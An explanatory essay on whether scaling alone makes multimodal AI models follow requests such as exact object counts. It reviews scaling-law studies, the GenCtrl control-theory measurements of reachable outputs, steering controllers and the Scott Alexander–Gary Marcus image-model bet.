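# Does Scale Alone Make Multimodal AI Controllable, or Is Dedicated Control Needed?

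## What scale, control and grounding mean

Multimodal AI models work with more than one kind of data. Some take in pictures, sound or video along with text and answer in words. Others produce pictures or video from a written request, or turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more data with more computing power. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough to make a model do what a user asks, or whether it also needs dedicated control mechanisms.

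Suppose a user asks for a picture of exactly seven cups, with the red one on the left, and the model draws six cups or puts the red one in the middle. The developer has at least three ways to fix this. She can train a larger model on more pictures and see whether the mistake goes away. She can keep the model and add a component that steers it, such as a second network that takes a map with seven marked positions and pushes the drawing to follow the map. Or she can leave the counting to an ordinary program that loops seven times, places a cup on each pass and paints the leftmost one red. A correct program will not miscount, but somebody has to supply it with a cup to draw, and the next request needs a new program.

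*Scale alone* means training a larger model with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), more data and more compute, while keeping the architecture, training objective and kind of data fixed. *Dedicated control* means a component, training stage or outside system whose purpose is to make the output meet a stated requirement, such as the steering network or the cup-placing program. *Controllability* is the degree to which a user can get a requested output from any starting point, which control theory can define exactly. *Calibration* is how closely the output matches the requested value, so a model that draws eight cups when the user wants seven is better calibrated than one that draws three. *Compositionality* is the ability to build a correct whole from parts. A model may be able to draw seven cups, and to draw a red cup on the left, but still fail when a request combines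 them.

### How pictures get into a model and out of it

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Language models work on tokens, short pieces of text that the network represents as lists of numbers, and they learn by predicting the next token. To input an image, engineers divide it into patches. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) resized each image to 224 by 224 pixels and cut it into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A single layer of arithmetic turns the colour values of each patch into a list of numbers as long as a text token's, and the same network then processes patches and words together. Many other models first pass the image through a vision encoder, a separate network already trained on large numbers of images, which gives the language model richer descriptions of what each region contains.

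The input has no unit that corresponds to a cup. One cup may cover twenty patches or share a patch with its neighbour, so the network has to form the count internally. The training signal for that can be indirect. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), the loss applied only to text tokens, so visual tokens received a learning signal only when the model used them to predict text. In models without a pretrained encoder, the loss fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. Across that drop, the share of attention to visual tokens in one middle layer rose from 0.217 to 0.645. Chen and colleagues suspect that the network ignores visual tokens until they become useful, then learns quickly.

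Diffusion models do the opposite job: they make an image or video by removing noise step by step. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained a single network to predict text and to generate images, using a variant known as flow matching. In training, software takes a compressed representation z₀ of a real picture and mixes it with random noise ε:

zₜ = (1 − t)·ε + t·z₀

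At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean picture. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption, and learns to predict z₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the picture. Training minimizes the squared error of that prediction. To generate a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and takes 25 steps along the predicted directions. A decoder then turns the result into pixels.

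Squared error has no term for the number of cups, so an eighth cup in the background may add about as much error as a badly placed shadow. Tong and colleagues did include one technique that makes the picture follow the text more closely. They hid the caption in 10% of training cases, so the network learned to draw both with and without one. During generation, the software compares the two predictions and exaggerates the difference. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, is arguably a small piece of dedicated control inside a model that most people would call general.

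### What a scaling law predicts

Before training a large model, engineers want to know how good it will be, and they can forecast one quantity quite well. The usual formula is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss on held-out data, which for text measures how little probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because the data are partly unpredictable. A and B set how much a finite model and finite data add to the loss, and the exponents a and b set how fast those additions shrink as N and D grow. Researchers train many small models, fit the five constants, and extrapolate.

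Shukor and colleagues did this with 457 models of roughly 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters. The models were *natively* multimodal, meaning they were trained on images and text together from the start. The more common practice is to join a finished vision encoder to a finished language model. For the basic design, averaged over three kinds of data, the fit gave E = 1.904, a = 0.301 and b = 0.335. Doubling the parameters therefore removes about 19% of the model-size penalty, and doubling the data removes about 21% of the data penalty. For the best models at each compute budget, the loss fell as compute to the power −0.049, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. This rate barely depended on the design or the data mix. The exponent was −0.0494 for models with a separate vision encoder, also trained from scratch, and −0.0492 for models without one. Across four blends of captions,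 mixed web documents and plain text, it ranged from −0.046 to −0.049.

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked loss on text and on multimodal data separately. It estimated that a model trained on one multimodal token for every ten text tokens needs 4.7% more total compute to match a text-only model on text, and 16.9% more with three multimodal tokens for every ten. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) extended the formula to text, images and audio using 268 training runs. In three runs kept out of the fit, the extended law predicted eight of nine losses to within 2.6%.

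They found that image understanding and image generation responded differently to the same training mixture. In a separate refit, extra text helped understanding (a transfer coefficient of +0.400) and hurt generation (−0.716), so a mixture that improves a model's answers about cups could, at the same budget, worsen its drawings of them. Repeated data also helped much less than new data. A third pass over the same images was worth 23% of a pass over new ones, and a fifth pass only 3%.

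The smooth scaling curve seems robust across studies, but its constants do not carry over well from one to another. The best model size for multimodal data grows with compute C roughly as C^0.53 in the fits of Shukor and colleagues, C^0.50 for images in those of Khandelwal and colleagues, and between C^0.62 and C^0.69 in those of Wu and colleagues. Khandelwal and colleagues expect their coefficients to change with the choice of tokeniser, architecture and data quality.

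But the curve describes loss, which is different from how well a model follows a request. Shukor and colleagues call the link between loss and performance on actual tasks unclear, although in one small check their three designs ranked the same way on question answering (46.8, 47.6 and 48.2% on average) as they did on loss. There is more evidence for language models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely change the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) questions the common assumption that average loss is enough to predict performance on every task. Average loss is especially unsuited to the cups example, because the difference between six and seven cups affects very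 few tokens or patches.

Scale brings abilities that nobody trained for directly. Wu and colleagues measured how much a model gains from seeing three worked examples before a question. The gain rose from about zero in their smallest model to 2.43 points in their largest, which has 3 billion active parameters. Most of the gain came in spatial reasoning. The examples had no effect or hurt performance on reading text in images.

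*Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (2023) tested obedience more directly, in text models. It compared instructions that fit what a model had already learned with neutral ones and with ones that contradicted it, such as an order to write "negative" for a positive review. Larger models did better on the first two kinds. This pattern did not hold for contradictory instructions, where the performance gap was 11.8% for ChatGPT and 15.7% for GPT-4, the stronger model. Both models are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the test can distinguish following an instruction from doing what was likely anyway, which a lower loss cannot.

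### A strict claim and a loose one

People who say that scale will fix the cups may mean a strict claim or a loose one. The strict claim is that scale alone will bring control, where scale means more parameters, data and compute with the same architecture, objective and kind of data. The loose claim is that *general training* will bring control. General training covers any improvement to a model that was not made to add a particular form of control, including scale, better data, new architectures and training a model to reason before it answers.

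A new image generator usually differs from its predecessor in several of these ways at once, and its maker may not publish which. If it draws the seven cups correctly, that supports the loose claim but doesn't test the strict one. Sceptics can therefore say scaling has failed by refuting the strict claim, while optimists can say it has worked by pointing to the new product. The public argument between the blogger Scott Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus over image generators can be read either way. Studies like that of Shukor and colleagues come closest to testing the strict claim because they hold so much constant, but they mainly measure loss.

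Some prominent advocates of scaling have moved from one claim towards the other. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, divides recent history into an age of research up to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and a new age of research after that, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Someone who holds that view can still expect general training to deliver control, but can hardly expect size alone to do so.

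The line between general training and dedicated control is also unclear. After the main training run, developers often fine-tune a model on human judgements of its answers. This stage counts as dedicated control because its purpose is to make the model follow instructions. But it adds no separate component and improves behaviour on all kinds of requests, so a supporter of general training could reasonably count it as general training too.

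### The argument for general methods

The best-known argument for leaving out special machinery is *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019). It draws on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods which exploit growing computation win in the end, "and by a large margin". In chess, massive search outperformed programs that relied on human understanding of the game, and it beat the world champion in 1997. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods that used more computation and less human knowledge overtook early systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that building in researchers' knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an approach that scales.

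On this view, a component for counting cups isn't worth building. It may work now, but it ties the system to one person's idea of what a scene contains and takes time away from developing a method that improves by itself. Sutton lists space, objects and symmetries among the things designers should stop trying to build in.

A recent comparison by Chen and colleagues of multimodal models with and without a pretrained vision encoder offers a parallel. The encoder is not a control device, but it gives a model a head start that should matter less with scale if Sutton is right. Within the range they measured, models without the encoder needed more compute to reach the same multimodal loss, and the disadvantage narrowed as compute grew. Extrapolation predicts that these models would catch up at about 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, far below the compute used for a recent flagship model. The predicted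 catch-up point comes sooner for science questions, which rely on language, and much later for captions and for reading text in images.

In his essay, Sutton defends two methods, search and learning, and never says that enlarging a fixed model is enough, so the essay supports the loose claim better than the strict one. He has since expressed doubts about large language models, the systems that people most often defend with his essay. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he grants that these models use massive computation, but points out that they also absorb a great deal of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He objects that a model which predicts text has no goal, and that without a goal "there's no right thing to say".

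### The argument for dedicated control

Defenders of dedicated control start from much the same observation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, contrasts predicting the next token on a web page with following the user's instructions "helpfully and safely". A model can become very good at the first without doing the second. To address this, OpenAI collected human comparisons of model outputs and fine-tuned the model on them.

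The same reasoning applies to pictures. Suppose people who post photographs captioned "seven cups" sometimes show six or eight, because one is out of frame or they did not count. A model that has learned the relation between captions and photographs perfectly will reproduce those errors as often as people make them. Its loss has reached E, so increasing N or D cannot lower it further, yet some users who ask for seven cups will get six. Captions have no equivalent of the rules that determine who has won a chess game.

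Supporters of general training respond that the model could be given more accurate captions or, as Sutton would prefer, trained towards a goal. That response gives up the strict claim. It also raises the question of who specifies the goal, because a reward for drawing the requested number of cups is already a stated requirement.

### The argument for grounding

A third position is that the problem lies deeper than the objective, in whether anything inside the system is about cups at all. In the classic statement of this position, *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. A computer that manipulates symbols purely by their shape is in the same situation,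 and any meaning its output has comes from the people who read it.

Harnad proposed building meaning up from the senses. A system first forms internal copies of what reaches its sensors, which let it tell one input from another. It then learns which features reliably separate, say, horses from everything else, and a name attached to those features is grounded. Grounded names can then combine to define new ones. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes and learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes could identify a zebra at first sight. Harnad suggested neural networks as the mechanism for learning the features.

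The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that training a model on millions of photographs does not ensure that it meets these conditions. They distinguish five senses of grounding and argue that the central one is referential grounding, in which an internal state is connected to the thing it is supposed to be about. In their view, training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for that connection, so a text-only model might have it and a vision-language model might lack it. They think fine-tuning on human feedback can help supply it, which would make a form of dedicated control one route to grounding. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) puts more weight on ordinary training. People's talk about the world leaves patterns in language, and training may turn those patterns into stable numerical relations inside the model.

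The philosophical question may seem irrelevant to a user who only wants the right picture, and Harnad partly agreed. He wrote in a footnote that grounding is strictly a problem for theories of the mind, and that an engineer has no reason to ask for more if ungrounded symbols produce all the performance needed. But he added that grounding might still improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. This weaker, practical claim can be tested. In this sense, *grounded understanding* requires a model to have internal states that track what words and pixels refer to, and to use those states when it answers or acts. A model could have such states without using them. In the cups example, some state would have to change when the number of cups changes, and the drawing or answer would have to depend on that state.

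## Measuring whether a model can be steered: the GenCtrl study

If a user asks for seven cups and gets six, she doesn't know whether the model could have drawn seven, because rewording the request or pointing out the missing cup might have worked. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) examines which outputs a user can get from a model and how closely those outputs match the request. It takes its definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems such as aircraft and power grids, and applies them to language models and image generators.

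### A conversation as a control system

In this framework, the *state* x is the opening text at first, and after that the model's latest reply or picture. The *input* u is anything the user changes to influence the next reply, which in these experiments was always a prompt. A *readout* h, such as an object detector, turns the reply into a measurement, and that measurement is the *output* y. In the cups example, the state is the picture and the output is the number six. After t turns,

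xₜ = φ(xₜ₋₁, …, x₀; uₜ₋₁, …, u₀) and yₜ = h(xₜ)

Here φ is the model. The method treats it as a sealed box, so it works on any model that accepts prompts.

The *reachable set* contains every output that some sequence of allowed inputs can produce from a given start:

R(x₀, U, t) = { y : some u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ in U give yₜ = y }

U is the set of allowed inputs. If every prompt in U produces between one and six cups, seven is outside the reachable set, even if a prompt outside U would produce it.

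Users start from many points, though. The *controllable set* contains the outputs that are reachable from every possible start. A single unusual start could leave this set empty, so Cheng and colleagues mostly use the *α-controllable set*, the outputs reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of starts. In their example, a conversation can open in four ways (with nothing, "Hi", "Hello" or "Hey"), and the user then asks for a sentence of a certain length. If lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from exactly three of the four openings, they belong to the α-controllable set for α = 0.25.

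These sets show only whether some input produces a given output. Suppose a model draws three cups when the user asks for seven, and seven when she asks for three. Both numbers are controllable, since a user who knew this could get either, but the model is badly calibrated. Cheng and colleagues therefore measure calibration separately, using two correlations and the average gap between request and output. Spearman's ρ is high if the output rises whenever the request does, and Pearson's R is high if the output rises linearly with the request. A model that always drew twice as many objects as requested would score 1 on both correlations, but for requests from 0 to 20 it would be off by ten on average.

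A model can also follow most requests without being controllable. SmolLM3-3B, a small language model, usually gave an even or odd number as requested. But its success depended on how the conversation opened, and it failed the controllability test.

### How many samples are enough

Nobody can try every prompt, so the GenCtrl software estimates reachable sets by sampling. It draws inputs at random, runs the conversation and records which outputs appear. For a continuous output such as colour saturation, it first divides the range into bins. Let N be the number of possible outputs, p the smallest probability the researcher cares about, and δ the accepted risk of missing something. An output with probability p or more escapes all m samples with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance of missing at least one of N such outputs is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Keeping this below δ requires

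m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )

The formula includes N because m samples can contain at most m different outputs. For counts from 0 to 20, N is 21. With p = δ = 0.05, log(0.05/21) / log(0.95) is 117.8, so the researcher needs 118 samples from each start. In a check on one language model, about 40 samples were enough, although the formula gave 104.

Cheng and colleagues set p to 0.05 in all their experiments. A model that counted perfectly and received each of the 21 requests equally often would produce each number 4.8% of the time. This is just under the threshold, so strictly the guarantee would cover none of the numbers. Lowering p to 1/21 fixes this and raises the number of samples required only to 124.

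To estimate the controllable set, the software repeats the sampling from k random starts and keeps the outputs that appeared every time. An output reachable from fewer than 1 − α of starts survives with probability below (1 − α)ᵏ. Let ε be the amount of wrongly kept output that the researcher will tolerate, and δ_C the accepted risk of exceeding it. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be much larger than its average, then gives

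k ≥ log(ε·δ_C) / log(1 − α)

With α = 0.1 and ε = δ_C = 0.05, log(0.0025) / log(0.9) is 56.9, so the researcher needs 57 starts.

That makes 57 × 118 = 6,726 samples, which is still too few for a reliable overall result. The overall confidence is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ)ᵏ, which falls to about 5% if each of 57 starts has a 5% risk. The software therefore sets δ much lower to keep overall confidence at 95%. For 21 counts, this takes roughly 61 starts with 218 samples each, or about 13,300 pictures.

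The procedure is also stricter than the definition it estimates. An output reachable from 95% of starts belongs in the α-controllable set for α = 0.1, but it has only about a 5% chance of appearing from all 57 sampled starts. Cheng and colleagues write in a footnote that their estimate has no false negatives, which seems to be a mistake. Some of the models they call uncontrollable may be closer to passing than the results suggest. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a looser rule that keeps any output found from a large enough share of starts. It gives the same formula for the number of starts, although the formula's proof relied on the strict rule.

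### Image generators

The image experiments covered four open models (SDXL, DMD2 and two versions of FLUX), all small by the standards of 2026. In the counting test, the prompt was "White background. [N] [object]s.", with N from 0 to 20 and 80 classes of everyday object. An object detector counted the objects in each image. The best model, FLUX-s, had a median ρ and R above 0.9, so it drew more objects when the prompt asked for more. But its median error was 3.52 objects, compared with an average error of 5.2 for always drawing ten objects and 7.0 for drawing a random number. The error varied widely with the kind of object, and some of it may come from the detector, since twenty overlapping objects are hard to count.

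Location was harder to control. The prompt specified one object in the centre or one of the four corners. FLUX-s reached all five positions and was the most accurate, but the models tended to put the object in the centre and used the top corners least.

Cheng and colleagues call colour saturation "not controllable" in the main text but "theoretically controllable" for two models in a caption. The caption fits their definition better, because FLUX-s and SDXL produced pictures across the whole range from 0 to 100% saturation. However, the saturation of each picture had almost nothing to do with the percentage requested, with a correlation below 0.1. People rarely put saturation percentages in image captions, so the models probably had little chance to learn what the numbers meant. If so, more data of the same kind would help little, but captions that stated the saturation might help a lot.

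Every image run began from the same blank state, so these experiments measured reachable sets from that state. They did not test whether the prompts would work mid-conversation, after earlier pictures and corrections.

They also used one fixed wording per task, and a person might do better by rephrasing. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* with 277 people and ten image models, including DALL-E 3. They divide a user's disappointment into two parts. The *producibility gap* is the difference between the ideal picture and the best one the model can make, and the *steerability gap* is the difference between that best picture and the one the user ends up with. To isolate steerability, they had each model generate the goal picture itself, so that it was known to be producible, and then gave people five attempts to reproduce it with the same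 model.

Other participants rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Much of the improvement seems to have been luck, because a language model that rewrote each user's first prompt without seeing the goal picture achieved 52% of the human improvement in the same number of tries. Within a model family, larger versions did only marginally better.

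Vafa and colleagues then added a form of dedicated control. After the first prompt, the user chose between variations of the picture, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning decided how different the variations should be. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has only 860 million parameters, this more than doubled the average improvement in similarity score, from 0.025 to 0.053 for ordinary pictures and from 0.029 to 0.072 for abstract tile patterns. This is fairly direct evidence that a better interface can help users get more from abilities a model already has. The evidence against scale is weaker, because the size comparison covered only a few models, all of them now old.

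### What larger language models gained

Cheng and colleagues varied model size only for text. They asked Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters for a story with a formality between 0 and 1, as scored by a separate neural network. The prompt contained no examples. Coverage, the share of the range that falls inside the estimated controllable set, kept rising up to the largest model. Calibration improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, at 4 billion according to the text and around 8 billion according to a caption. (The two also disagree on whether the conversations lasted five turns or one.)

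The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, still had an average error of about 0.25. Random formality would give an error of 0.33. A model that ignored the request and always wrote at a formality of 0.5 would have an error of exactly 0.25, so the largest model did no better on this measure, although its writing did become somewhat more formal when more formality was requested.

The coverage results give some support to the view that scale brings control. The larger models could produce more of the range, and perhaps users only need to learn how to ask for it. Results on other tasks also give this view some support, since control of string length improved up to 14 billion parameters and control of average word length jumped at 4 billion. But how users prompt the model also matters a great deal. With five worked examples in the prompt and up to five turns of feedback, the 4-billion-parameter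 Qwen model had full coverage of formality and a median error of 0.09, far better than the 14-billion-parameter model without examples.

That success was narrow. The model mostly copied the example closest to the requested formality and changed a few words. When the same model had five examples for average word length, its coverage was 7%. Feedback could also fail to correct an error. When the model was asked for a story that was 96.31% formal, it wrote one that scored 99.72%. After being told that this was too formal, it answered with "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once". Over the next turns it changed only the last few words, and the score stayed near 99.6%. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also found that a few examples helped with broad targets, but that for very specific targets more examples helped less and could even hurt.

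The sweep also does not isolate the effect of scale. The Qwen model in the main formality test had been instruction-tuned, which is a form of dedicated control. If the other sizes had been too, the results show what size adds after that training. A better comparison would vary both size and control. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) comes close, again in text. For requests that combined three behaviours, it compared plain instructions with special tokens trained to produce particular behaviours.

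| Model size | Plain instructions | Trained steering tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 52.1% | 59.5% |
| 14 billion parameters | 61.4% | 68.0% |

Both methods improved with model size, and the advantage of the trained tokens shrank only from 7.4 to 6.6 points. The smaller model with tokens came within two points of the larger model without them. This suggests that the gains from scale and dedicated control add up, at least over this small range of sizes.

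Results for *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal numbers while it runs, are more mixed. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that 5 of 23 concepts were steerable in a model with 160 million parameters and 9 in one with 6.9 billion, but the count had levelled off by 2.8 billion. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found no detectable trend with size in Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters, although steering still had a clear effect in models of 24 to 72 billion.

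### Control theory in larger multimodal models

Later work has applied control theory to bigger models that handle images, video or robot actions, mostly to build controllers and less often to measure what is reachable. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a simple controller that acts on a model's layers. A linear sensor reads a feature ζ, such as the speed of a robot, from the layer's activations h:

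ζ = W·h + b

The user sets an allowed range for ζ. While ζ stays within that range, the controller does nothing. If ζ rises above the upper limit ζ_max, the controller adds the smallest change that brings it back, (ζ_max − ζ)·W/‖W‖². The model doesn't need retraining. In simulation, this controller slowed down the robot policy π0.5 without lowering its success rate.

Video models are harder to control in this way because their internal states are orders of magnitude larger than those of language models. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (2026) therefore compresses the activations of models such as Wan 2.1-14B into a much smaller space and computes the corrections there.

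The most detailed results come from *AROMA* (Zhang, 2026), which tested a controller on an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model that counts objects in pictures. The controller adjusts 4 of the 128 dimensions of one attention head, a small part of the network that influences the count. It calculates the smallest step that should make a target number the model's preferred answer, takes a small part of that step, and recalculates, up to 20 times. On 112 questions that the model had answered wrongly, the controller reached the correct number in 81% of cases, compared with 15% for steps of the same size in a fixed direction. With the controller on, the model wrote the correct number 80 times.

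But the controller had been given the correct number. When it had to choose its own target, a bad selection rule lowered accuracy by 18.5 points. A more careful version acted on only 0.8% of inputs and aimed for the model's second most likely answer. On a preselected group of 630 questions, it beat a simpler steering policy by 4.3 points. Zhang sums up the difficulty as "reachable is not useful". A user who asks for a picture of seven cups supplies the target, but when a user asks how many cups there are, a controller can help only if something in the system has counted them correctly.

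None of this extends the GenCtrl size sweep to images. When Amo Alonso and Pavone returned to reachability in November 2026, they still used a text model, with 4 billion parameters, as their example. The measurement also needs more samples when a request has several parts. Asking for both a count and one of five positions raises N from 21 to 105, and with p lowered to 1/105, the samples needed per start rise from 124 to 800.

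Amo Alonso and Pavone nevertheless suggest that regulators could use such estimates as certificates, which they say would hold "independent of any particular prompt distribution". *GenCtrl* does not support this claim, since Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees do not transfer to new prompts, readouts or starting states. They also checked by hand that some input could produce the extreme formality values, so a verdict of "not controllable" means only that the chosen prompts failed. Similarly, a model judged controllable on prompts like "White background. 7 cups." may still fail when the user words the request differently.

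## A three-year bet on image models and complex descriptions

The GenCtrl image experiments varied one property at a time, such as the number of objects or the position of one object, but people usually want several properties to be right in the same picture. In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet Vitor, a commenter on his blog, $100 that image models would be able to produce such pictures within three years. Alexander won in June 2025, and Gary Marcus then disputed what the win meant.

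### The terms

OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, which drew attractive pictures but often combined their parts wrongly. When Alexander asked it for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, one result was a cross between the woman and the raven. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most such problems. Vitor thought this naive. He argued that DALL-E 2 could not grasp meanings that require an internal model of the world. Language models, he said, had the same weakness and did well only on vague requests. He thought that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with all of a person's intellectual abilities.

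Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), a post on Alexander's blog, lists the five prompts they agreed on. In slightly different words, they were:

- a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library, where a raven sits on her shoulder and holds a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who looks at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
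- a 3D render of an astronaut in space who holds a fox with lipstick on
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025, the best available image model would make ten pictures for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one picture was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. These terms were generous. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Alexander could win with three correct pictures out of fifty, or 6%.

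Alexander gave his reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022). Marcus had published simple questions that the language model GPT-2 got wrong. Alexander asked a newer version of GPT-3 nine of them and counted between five and seven good answers. On six questions that the original GPT-3 had failed, he gave the newer version 4.5 points. He expected image models to improve in the same way, and a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" to solve all of DALL-E 2's problems. This is close to the strict claim that scale alone brings control. He granted that language models might still lack something humans have, but thought Marcus's examples had not shown it, because newer models kept getting them right.

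### Five scores in three years

Alexander scored DALL-E 2 at 0 out of 5. Three months later, he claimed to have won the bet in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022). He had tried the prompts on Google's Imagen, replacing people with robots because Imagen would not draw humans, and judged the images of the cat, the llama and the basketball correct.

Many readers disagreed, so Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluators, asked ten of them to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. The ten split evenly on the llama, because the round object at its rear might not have been a bell. Nobody accepted the fox, which had no visible lipstick, or the farmer, who did not look like a farmer. Imagen had only one clear success, and Alexander withdrew his claim. Evaluators who compared the two models directly preferred Imagen on three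 prompts and DALL-E 2 on the other two, so the improvement was smaller than Alexander had thought.

Surge AI tried again in January 2024. Midjourney got none of its 50 pictures right. DALL-E 3 got 11 right, far more than the minimum of three, but nine of those showed the cat and two showed the farmer. It never put the bell on the llama's tail or the key in the raven's mouth. DALL-E 3 got some combinations right almost every time and never managed others, so more attempts at the llama would probably not have helped.

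Alexander himself graded the next set, which Google's Imagen 3 produced in late 2024. The bell was finally on the tail, but the fox still had no lipstick and the raven picture was not stained glass. He scored the set 3 out of 5, tried without success to get Surge AI's founder to confirm the score, and left the bet open.

On 1 June 2025 a reader gave the prompts to GPT-4o, which had gained a new image generator in March. It got all five scenes right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, although he accepted the basketball as red only because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Vitor conceded too. He complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms and announced results without consulting him, and Alexander apologised in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*.

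| Model | Grader | Cat | Farmer | Llama | Fox | Raven | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Alexander | no | no | no | no | no | 0/5 |
| Imagen, September 2022 | Surge AI | yes | no | split | no | no | 1/5 |
| DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Surge AI | yes | yes | no | no | no | 2/5 |
| Imagen 3, late 2024 | Alexander | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3/5 |
| GPT-4o, June 2025 | Alexander, Gwern | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5/5 |

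### Marcus's reply

The day after Alexander announced his win, Marcus accepted in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won the bet and that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2. But he rejected the suggestion that AI had mastered compositionality in images.

He pointed out that the prompts had been public for three years. They could have entered the training data, and a developer who knew about them could have hired contractors to produce similar examples. GPT-4o might then have learned these scenes without gaining a more general ability.

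Marcus also thought that a few correct pictures would be weak evidence even if no prompt had leaked. Anyone who concludes from success on some prompts that a model has mastered composition in general is assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. Similarly, psychologists can rarely tell from a handful of answers which mental process a person used, because many different processes can produce the same answer.

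Marcus says he found half a dozen clear new failures in less than an hour. He asked GPT-4o to draw five figures side by side on a stage, in a fixed order: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child with a donkey in its arms and a doctor holding a wheelless bicycle. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. GPT-4o also misread its own pictures when he asked it to find the errors. He predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because he thinks the limits are built into large language models.

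In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answered the charge about leaked prompts by saying that GPT-4o also succeeded on other prompts of about the same difficulty. One reader reported in the comments that ChatGPT had correctly drawn a new arrangement of coloured blocks and a horse riding a cowboy, but made many mistakes with a woman writing left-handed and wearing a watch showing 3:20. DALL-E 3 came out more than a year after the original prompts became public and still failed three of them, so leaked prompts seem unlikely to be the main reason for GPT-4o's success. But Alexander's answer does not refute Marcus's second objection, since a model with a limited ability would also pass other prompts of similar difficulty.

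### Deeper patterns and longer descriptions

Alexander sees no sharp line between matching patterns and understanding. He thinks models move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and people call it understanding once the patterns are as deep as the ones humans can match. He had made a related argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), after asking a five-year-old Marcus's questions for GPT. She got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%. Adults do much better, but Alexander doubts they have a faculty the child lacks. He thinks human models of the world are also messy approximations.

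Alexander admits that GPT-4o still failed a harder prompt. He had asked for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a red basketball under one arm and reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet, while a raven with a key in its mouth sits on the fox's shoulder. He compares the model to a person who hears a long description once and must keep all of it in mind. He expects the problem to go away when models can draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and then continue. He leaves open whether training will produce that skill or developers will add it by hand, in which case the last step would come from dedicated control.

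Simple arithmetic supports him up to a point. Suppose a description contains n requirements and a model meets each one with probability p, independently of the others. It meets all of them with probability pⁿ. A model that meets each requirement 95% of the time will meet all of them only 60% of the time when there are ten (0.95¹⁰ = 0.599). At 99% each, it will succeed 90% of the time. With twenty requirements, the two figures fall to 36% and 82%. Halving the error rate lets the user include about twice as many requirements with the same chance of success.

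On this model, a critic can always make an image generator fail by lengthening the description, however good the generator is. The fox prompt has about ten requirements, so even a fairly accurate generator would often fail it. Marcus could therefore be right about 2027 even if Alexander is right that AI models differ from people only in degree.

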